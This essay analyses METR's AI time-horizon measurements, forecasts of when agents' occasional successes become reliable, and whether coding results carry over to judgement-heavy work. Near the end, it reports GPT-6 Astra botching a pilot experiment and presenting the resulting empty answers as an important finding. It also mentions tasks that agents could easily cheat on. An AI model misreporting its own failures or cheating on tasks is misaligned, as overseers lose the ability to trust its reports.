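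The 80% horizon is not quite independent evidence. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a curve with only two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon because the fitted curve becomes shallower.

The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, which now matter most. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

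Changing the tasks also changed the trend. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. One early GPT-4 model's horizon dropped by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%.

### The November 2026 results

By May 2026 METR was warning that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also covers more open-ended work, where models did worse.

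A rough check gives a somewhat slower rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour on the older tasks. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 21 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.4 months. The two horizons were measured on different tasks, so this check can't show that the 3.6-month figure is wrong.

Nine days after METR's report, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, though it may rest on a few successful attempts or on an estimate. ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend:

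- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- The confidence intervals for individual models' horizons widened by 14%.
- Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, as one would expect if those who failed would have needed longer.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

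Applying these results to the November figures gives a doubling time between about 3.2 and 4 months. The 27-hour horizon is much less certain and could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias in the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. If the true times for the longest tasks were double the recorded ones, recent horizons would double while the early ones stayed the same, adding one doubling over the same 21 months. In the rough check above, the doubling time would fall from 4.4 months to about 3.7.

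Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks using a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the earlier growth in horizons required little improvement in the models. The best models now have horizons well beyond 30 minutes, but it is unknown whether the steady relationship continues for tasks that take people several weeks.

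### Turning horizons into a waiting time

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. The 80% horizon has to double twice before models succeed on 80% of 16-hour tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 7.2 months. In general, if the horizons at two success rates differ by a factor r and both double every d months,

lag = d × log₂(r)

If every human time is off by the same factor, both horizons are off by that factor too, and the lag doesn't change. The lag is therefore more reliable than the 27-hour figure, as long as r and d are about right.

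The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025 that predicts r. In it, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however far it has got, and any failure is final. Success then falls by half with each additional stretch of a fixed length, like the decay of a radioactive material:

p = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 of T₅₀, and the 99% horizon is log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145 of it. An agent with a 27-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes.

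METR measured a wider gap than Ord's model predicts. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a factor of 5.5 compared with the model's 3.1. The table gives the lags for both the measured and predicted gaps, using a factor of five as a typical measured value and d = 3.6.

| Rise in success rate | Lag under Ord's model | Lag on METR's curve |
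|---|---|---|
| 5% to 50% | 8 months | 18 months |
| 50% to 80% | 6 months | 8 months |
| 50% to 95% | 14 months | 18 months |
| 50% to 99% | 22 months | 28 months |

The time a first success takes to become reliable depends heavily on how likely that success was. A model that has finished a project once may have had a 5% chance of success or a 50% chance, and going from 5% to 50% alone takes 8 to 18 months. Going from 5% to 95% takes about 21 months under Ord's model and almost three years on METR's curve.

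METR has measured only the step from 50% to 80% success with any confidence. If r is four to six, the range METR gives, that step takes 7 to 9 months at the current pace and would have taken 14 to 18 months at the 207-day pace. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. For example, if 2% of tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length.

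Some evidence supports using a single value of r for all models. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original curves, which have a separate slope for each model, with curves that share one slope and so give every model the same r. The shared-slope curves predicted unseen results better on 11 of the 12 measures.

The value of r is less certain, because the range of four to six dates from before METR corrected its fitting procedure. METR discovered in March 2026 that the procedure had included an unintended penalty. Penalties of this kind usually make a curve too shallow, which would exaggerate the gap between the two horizons.

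A statistical critique, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, suggests by contrast that the lag could be longer. Its full title describes METR's 80% horizons as an order of magnitude off. If the 50% horizons are about right, the 80% horizons must be too long, because making them ten times longer would put them above the 50% horizons. Dividing them by ten would make the gap between the two a factor of about 50, and the lag about 20 months. Until someone settles this, eight months is better read as METR's estimate of the lag before 80% success than as a reliable forecast.

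### Why the constant failure rate does not fit

Ord's model fails badly on very long projects. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Suppose Carlini's compiler would take a person 400 hours, the top of SWE-Marathon's range for building a whole program. Ord's model then gives Opus 4.6 a 2^(−400/12) chance of building it, or about one in ten billion. With a horizon of 66 hours, the top of METR's confidence interval, the chance is still 1.5%. METR's curve gives about 5% even with the 12-hour horizon.

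The comparison is unfair to Ord's model in some ways, since Carlini had sixteen agents, repaired the harness when they got stuck and chose an unusually well-specified project. But it shows that the model's main error is assuming that any failure ends the attempt. The compiler's agents made mistakes constantly and fixed most of them, and an agent with good tests can recover from thousands of errors.

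Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task and METR ran each task six times, GPT-5 would pass all six runs on only about one task in 64.

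Differences between tasks could explain the wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If every task followed Ord's model exactly, but half had a T₅₀ of one hour and the other half a T₅₀ of 16 hours, the 50% horizon across all the tasks would be about 3 hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes. That gap is a factor of 4.5, which is within METR's measured range, although the gap for each task separately is only 3.1.

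This changes how long someone should expect to wait for a particular project to become reliable. METR's curve describes success across a population of easy and hard tasks. In the example, the success rate on any single project would climb from 5% to 95% in 21 months (Ord's column of the table), rather than the three years suggested by METR's curve. If most tasks are closer to all-or-nothing, as GPT-5's results suggest, models could go from almost never completing one project to almost always completing it within a release or two, while still failing at another of the same length.

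### What successive models have done

The large projects and benchmarks can test these figures only where someone ran successive models on the same work.

| Work | Before | After | Time between | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 50% success | 80% success | 7 to 9 months, calculated | Occasional success became frequent |
| C compiler | Opus 4.5 failed on large programs | Opus 4.6 built Linux | Under three months | First reported success |
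| MirrorCode's pkl | Opus 4.6 failed after a billion tokens | Opus 4.7 rebuilt it | Results announced in April and June 2026 | First reported success |
| ViBench 2.0's eight public products | 3% of builds fully worked | 53% fully worked | Three releases of one model family | The average rose |

The compiler shows how quickly a first success can follow a clear failure, but not how long reliability takes, because Carlini reported one finished compiler and no success rate. If Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of finishing the compiler, METR's curve predicts that models reached an 80% chance around October 2026. If it had a 5% chance, the curve predicts 2028. Twenty attempts with a current model would easily distinguish these cases, and would cost about $400,000 if each attempt cost as much as the original.

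MirrorCode's leading model was Opus 4.6 in the preliminary results and Opus 4.7 in the full ones. The programs and the number of attempts also changed, so the two models can be compared directly only on pkl. Opus 4.6 failed to rebuild it and Opus 4.7 succeeded, but a single result from each could be luck. The leaderboard's three attempts per task would be more useful, because readers could count the programs that one model rebuilds once in three attempts and its successor rebuilds every time, which the average score alone doesn't show.

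**ViBench** comes closest to a record of rare success becoming common. The same eight products went from almost never working to working 53% of the time, which is still far from reliable. That figure could mean that the newest model always builds four of the products and almost never builds the others, or that it has an even chance with each, a difference that would matter to a customer.

None of the three follows a project from its first success to dependable success. METR's data on individual tasks are the right starting point for measuring that lag. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. As of February 2026, it solved the other ten only occasionally. Counting how many of those ten each later model solves every time would measure the lag directly,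 without assuming the shape of a curve.

The lag formula also works only if both horizons grow at the same rate, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they don't outside benchmarks. Naam compares estimated METR-style 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. For matching models, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, those gaps amount to 18 and 19 months. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR-based trend between June and October. If that continues, the wait for 80% success on such work will get longer with each new model.

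Part of the gap probably comes from the estimates, which convert a general index of benchmark scores into METR's units. The best 80% horizon in these estimates was 26.7 hours in September, about the same as the 50% horizon METR measured in November on its new tasks. METR's 80% horizon would be closer to five hours if it is, as usual, about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

### How the forecasts turned out

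On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised that estimate because recent progress might have been faster than the trend.

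By 5 March, Cotra thought this was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. One reason was that Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was estimated at 12 hours. Another was that agents had written a C compiler and a browser and ported a large game, projects that would each take a person weeks or months.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median and far below the March guess. Even if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 35 hours at the end of December, which is still within the January range.

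That doesn't settle the matter, because METR changed its tasks. Cotra's March guess was explicitly about the kind of tasks METR had then, and Cotra doubted that METR could make enough hard ones to measure the answer. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and doubling every 3.6 months gives about 74 hours by METR's November report and 96 by the end of the year. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours gives about 52 hours by the report. Both starting points give more than 27 hours, which suggests that the new tasks are harder for their length, that the February estimate was too high, or both. Treating 12 and 27 hours as points on one line would understate the rate of progress, since it implies a doubling time of eight months, more than twice what METR found.

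The January forecast therefore did well on the measure METR published. Nobody can score the March forecast properly, but it shows a risk in forecasting from large projects. Cotra had estimated a far longer time horizon for agents on extremely well-specified work than on METR's ordinary tasks, so success on a compiler is a poor guide to when agents will finish a vaguer job of the same length.

Kwa and colleagues made an earlier forecast that is easier to judge. Extrapolating their main trend, they predicted that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 gave 2027 as the most likely year, but they had little confidence in that estimate because it rested on seven models. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach 167 hours in about nine and a half months, in September 2027. Present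 evidence therefore favors the faster trend.

Forecasts have also been too high. A reply in tdo's thread points out that readers of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, took one of its graphs to predict an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of that year. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, which would put the model's 80% horizon at 53 to 80 minutes, so the forecast was too high by a factor of three or more.

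Such overestimates were the exception, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

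Even an optimist like Todd can underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. On the curve that relates capability to scores, that error equals about three and a half times the capability gain that takes a model from 50% to 73%. A forecaster whose timeline is a few model releases too slow can therefore expect a benchmark to be mostly unsolved when it is nearly saturated. Forecasts about a large project that models now finish one time in three would be open to the same error.

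Todd's results concern scores and revenue, not how often a model repeats a success, so they don't measure the lag. We also can't tell from past data whether the doubling time will hold. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's results about equally well, but their predictions differ greatly. For someone preparing for the next models, the lags at 3.6 months per doubling are a reasonable starting point, but each lag changes in proportion to the doubling time. At the 131-day rate that METR measured from 2023 to early 2026, the step from 50% to 80% takes ten months instead of eight.

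## Whether success on these projects carries over to ordinary work

An agent writing a C compiler has a published standard to follow and can check within seconds whether its latest change works. The engineers who moved Bun to Rust also had the old program and its tests to guide their agents. Someone choosing a research question or designing a chart often has to work out what is wanted first, and may wait weeks to learn whether the result was any good.

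Success on a compiler could therefore be misleading in two ways. Agents may do worse on ordinary work that takes people just as long, and they may also improve at it more slowly. If they do worse but improve at the same rate, Carlini's forecast is only delayed. For example, if their time horizon on ordinary work is one-tenth as long and doubles every 3.6 months, ordinary work is about a year behind. If they improve more slowly, the delay grows with every new model, and large coding projects become a poor guide to anything else.

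There is good reason to expect models to improve faster at coding than at work that is harder to check. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Newsroom America points out that this method is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have accelerated as much in harder-to-check work.

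### METR's judgement tasks

The November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues at METR includes a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

An agent that has designed an evaluation can run it to confirm that the code works, but it has no quick way to find out whether METR would learn anything from the results.

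*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports some progress. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". But a design that meets this minimum standard is evidently not always worth using.

These results are good evidence of a gap in performance, but they show little about how fast models are improving, because there were few tasks and nobody knows how much improvement separates "clearly below" from "borderline above". METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, whose group had tested agents on open-ended research, was not surprised that models fell short.

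### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It marked the results against a rubric listing everything it would expect from an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Epoch considers a task ready to automate only when the model's work meets every item.

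Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the items on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In November it tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee's work. They included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

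The October failures help explain why the standard is hard to meet. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models, and it set their token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A failing test would have alerted a coding agent to a mistake like this, but here the agent had to notice the mistake itself.

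Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one. The models could also suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. They generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples.

The models may be meeting the easier items, so the 65% doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to automating the work. But the fact that no model met the standard makes progress look slower than it is. Epoch AI dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove every task that models master, the models will fail all the remaining ones however good they get. The number of tasks removed each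 year would be a better measure of progress.

### Company code and simulated workdays

Some ordinary programming tasks have fairly precise instructions but depend on knowledge of one company's systems. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes ten tasks in private code licensed from companies. In one, a billing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses using the service set their own tax rate, some need a rate based on each customer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt regardless of the business's settings. If the tax authority's system rejects an address, the software has to report the problem and still issue the invoice.

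Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, with eight attempts at each task. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts (38.8%) and GPT-6 Astra in 27 (33.8%). Ten tasks are too few to rank them, since the standard error could be about 15 percentage points. The instructions are only slightly vague, so the low scores are better evidence of trouble with unfamiliar systems and business rules than with unclear goals.

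ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, gives agents less direction. Their responsibilities change during the day, and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant instruction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The best agents can evidently do a good deal of work without step-by-step instructions. However, the simulation's designers had to decide in advance what counts as a successful day, and in real jobs that is often undefined.

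### What OpenAI and Google measured on their own work

AI companies can also count how often their agents finish the jobs that employees give them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

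OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November. A "jagged frontier" means that models are good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. When employees delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

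Google published similar data in Gemini 4 Argon's model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits. Naam uses both companies' data to compare 80% time horizons, and his ratios imply about 9 minutes at Google and 12 minutes at OpenAI. Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a weak model can't explain Google's short horizon.

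A 12-minute horizon and OpenAI's claim about tasks that take a few days can both be true. If METR's curve passes through 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours, it gives 50% success at a little over two hours and about 20% at 24 hours, or three working days. Even though an agent on this curve would fail one in five 12-minute tasks, it would finish about one in five three-day tasks.

### Naam's argument

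Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, and that forecasts extrapolated from the results greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. To support this, he divides several benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon by the companies' internal figures.

| Estimate | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
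|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-based, for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmark-based, for the best model in September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The first row is the fairest test of whether benchmark results carry over, because the last row also reflects the difference between the best model and the companies' own models.

METR agrees with part of the argument. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR also says that benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. Choosing tasks this way could exaggerate the speed of progress, because it leaves out work on which models are improving little.

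### Whether the horizons are comparable

Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the gap, because his benchmark-based estimate for the best model in September was about five times what METR's November results imply. If his estimates for the matching models are also five times too high, the ratios of 33 and 41 fall to about 7 and 8.

Impossible tasks could explain much of what remains. Suppose 15% of the tasks that employees delegate can't be done, perhaps because the agent lacks access to some data or the idea was mistaken. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon is usually a fifth of the 50% horizon. Given that curve, the impossible tasks would cut the measured 80% horizon to about a fifth of its normal length, but the 50% horizon only to about two-thirds. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the agent couldn't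 reach 80% at any length.

Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. It matters because METR tries to remove such tasks. In January 2026 METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. Employers can't remove or change their tasks in the same way, so confusing tasks belong in a measure of how useful agents are. But people fail impossible tasks too, so a fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks.

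Companies and benchmarks may also measure human time differently. A researcher who knows a project might spend 20 minutes on a change that would take a skilled newcomer an hour, so the same job could count as short inside a company and long on a benchmark.

The 50% horizons are a better comparison because impossible tasks affect them less. METR measured up to 27 hours for the best public models, and OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours. The gap is still roughly tenfold, though the two figures come from different models. Errors in METR's human times are unlikely to explain it, since ErnestScribbler estimated that a large systematic error would change the horizons by a factor of about 2.3. The gap in level is therefore probably real, but closer to one year of progress than to the 18 or 19 months that Naam's ratios imply.

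Naam makes a more serious claim, that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than the benchmark trend. Growth may be slower because employees give agents harder work as the models improve. In September OpenAI reported that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often.

Suppose agents' success rate rises from 60% to 80% on clear tasks and from 20% to 40% on vague ones. If vague tasks also grow from a tenth of the work to half of it, overall success rises only 4 points, from 56% to 60%, even though agents improved by 20 points on each kind of task. OpenAI could check whether a changing mix of tasks is hiding improvement by giving June's tasks to October's models.

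Naam's comparison omits Anthropic, whose models came first in several of the tests above, because the company has published less detailed data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) would have been a natural source, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Whether hard-to-check work is improving more slowly

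The best general reply to Naam is Benjamin Todd's *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), which argues that critics confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check. Some answers are easier to check than others, but the difference is one of degree, so developers can use the same training methods on such work, though the methods take longer. Models can also apply some of what they learn from checkable tasks to other work. Todd accepts that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

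One of Todd's examples is LMCA, a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. But anyone who measures progress on a task has already found some way to score it, so Todd's evidence, like METR's, leaves out work that nobody knows how to score.

The Remote Labor Index is stronger evidence for Todd's view. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and counts a project as a success when evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and reported a score of 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

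According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, so the two scores correspond to 6 projects and 99. The odds of success therefore rose 27-fold in about 13 months. On METR's curve, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the odds of completing a task of fixed length would rise only 7- to 12-fold over the same period. Six successes are too few to estimate the 2025 success rate precisely, but even if the true rate was 5%, the odds rose 13-fold.

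So agents improved at freelance projects at least as fast as at METR's checkable tasks. Part of this improvement may have come from fixing simple faults. According to the same comment, 35.7% of failures in the original results were incomplete or malformed files, and 45.6% were work below a professional standard. An agent that learns to deliver complete files in the right format could gain many points without becoming a better designer.

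Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. The client supplies a brief and the necessary files, and the freelancer seldom needs to know much about the client's history or colleagues. The index is good evidence that agents are rapidly getting better at work that has no automatic tests, but weaker evidence about work inside an organisation.

### Which features of a task matter most

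A precise specification, quick feedback and a familiar domain could each explain where agents do well. Large coding projects usually have all three, so their results can't show which one matters. The table compares these projects with other kinds of work.

| Work | Precise specification | Quick feedback | Familiar domain | Best result described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Yes | Yes | Yes | Built Linux |
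| MirrorCode programs | Yes | Yes, from visible tests | Yes | 56% solved in the first full results |
| ProgramBench programs | Yes, but the agent has to discover it | Only from its own experiments | Yes | 0.5% solved by May 2026 |
| Tasks in private company code | Mostly | Partly | Standard tools, unfamiliar systems | 38.8% |
| Freelance projects | A client's brief | Little | Varies | 41.3% |
| Epoch AI's staff work | Partly | Little | Partly | 65% of rubric items, but no task at the employee standard |
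| Designing evaluations for METR | No | Little | Partly | None useful |

Quick feedback is probably the biggest factor in how well models do on programming projects. Opus 4.7 did far better on MirrorCode than on ProgramBench, although both define the correct behaviour exactly. MirrorCode's visible tests are the most likely reason.

A precise specification is therefore not enough by itself. It may help mostly by making feedback possible, since a programmer can write a test only after someone has decided what the right answer is.

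Models can do poorly in an unfamiliar domain even when a task is easy to specify and check. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on software tasks but about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, even though anyone can tell whether the coffee has been made. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may perceive much better.

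A task's length is sometimes a poor guide to whether a model will succeed at it. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need, and a METR researcher could not explain the result.

None of these comparisons changes only one feature. An easy first step would be to rerun Epoch AI's pilot experiment, adding only an automatic warning whenever a run returned no answer. If GPT-6 Astra then raised the token limit, a lack of feedback would largely explain its original mistake. If it still reported the empty answers as a discovery, it would need more than better feedback to do good research.
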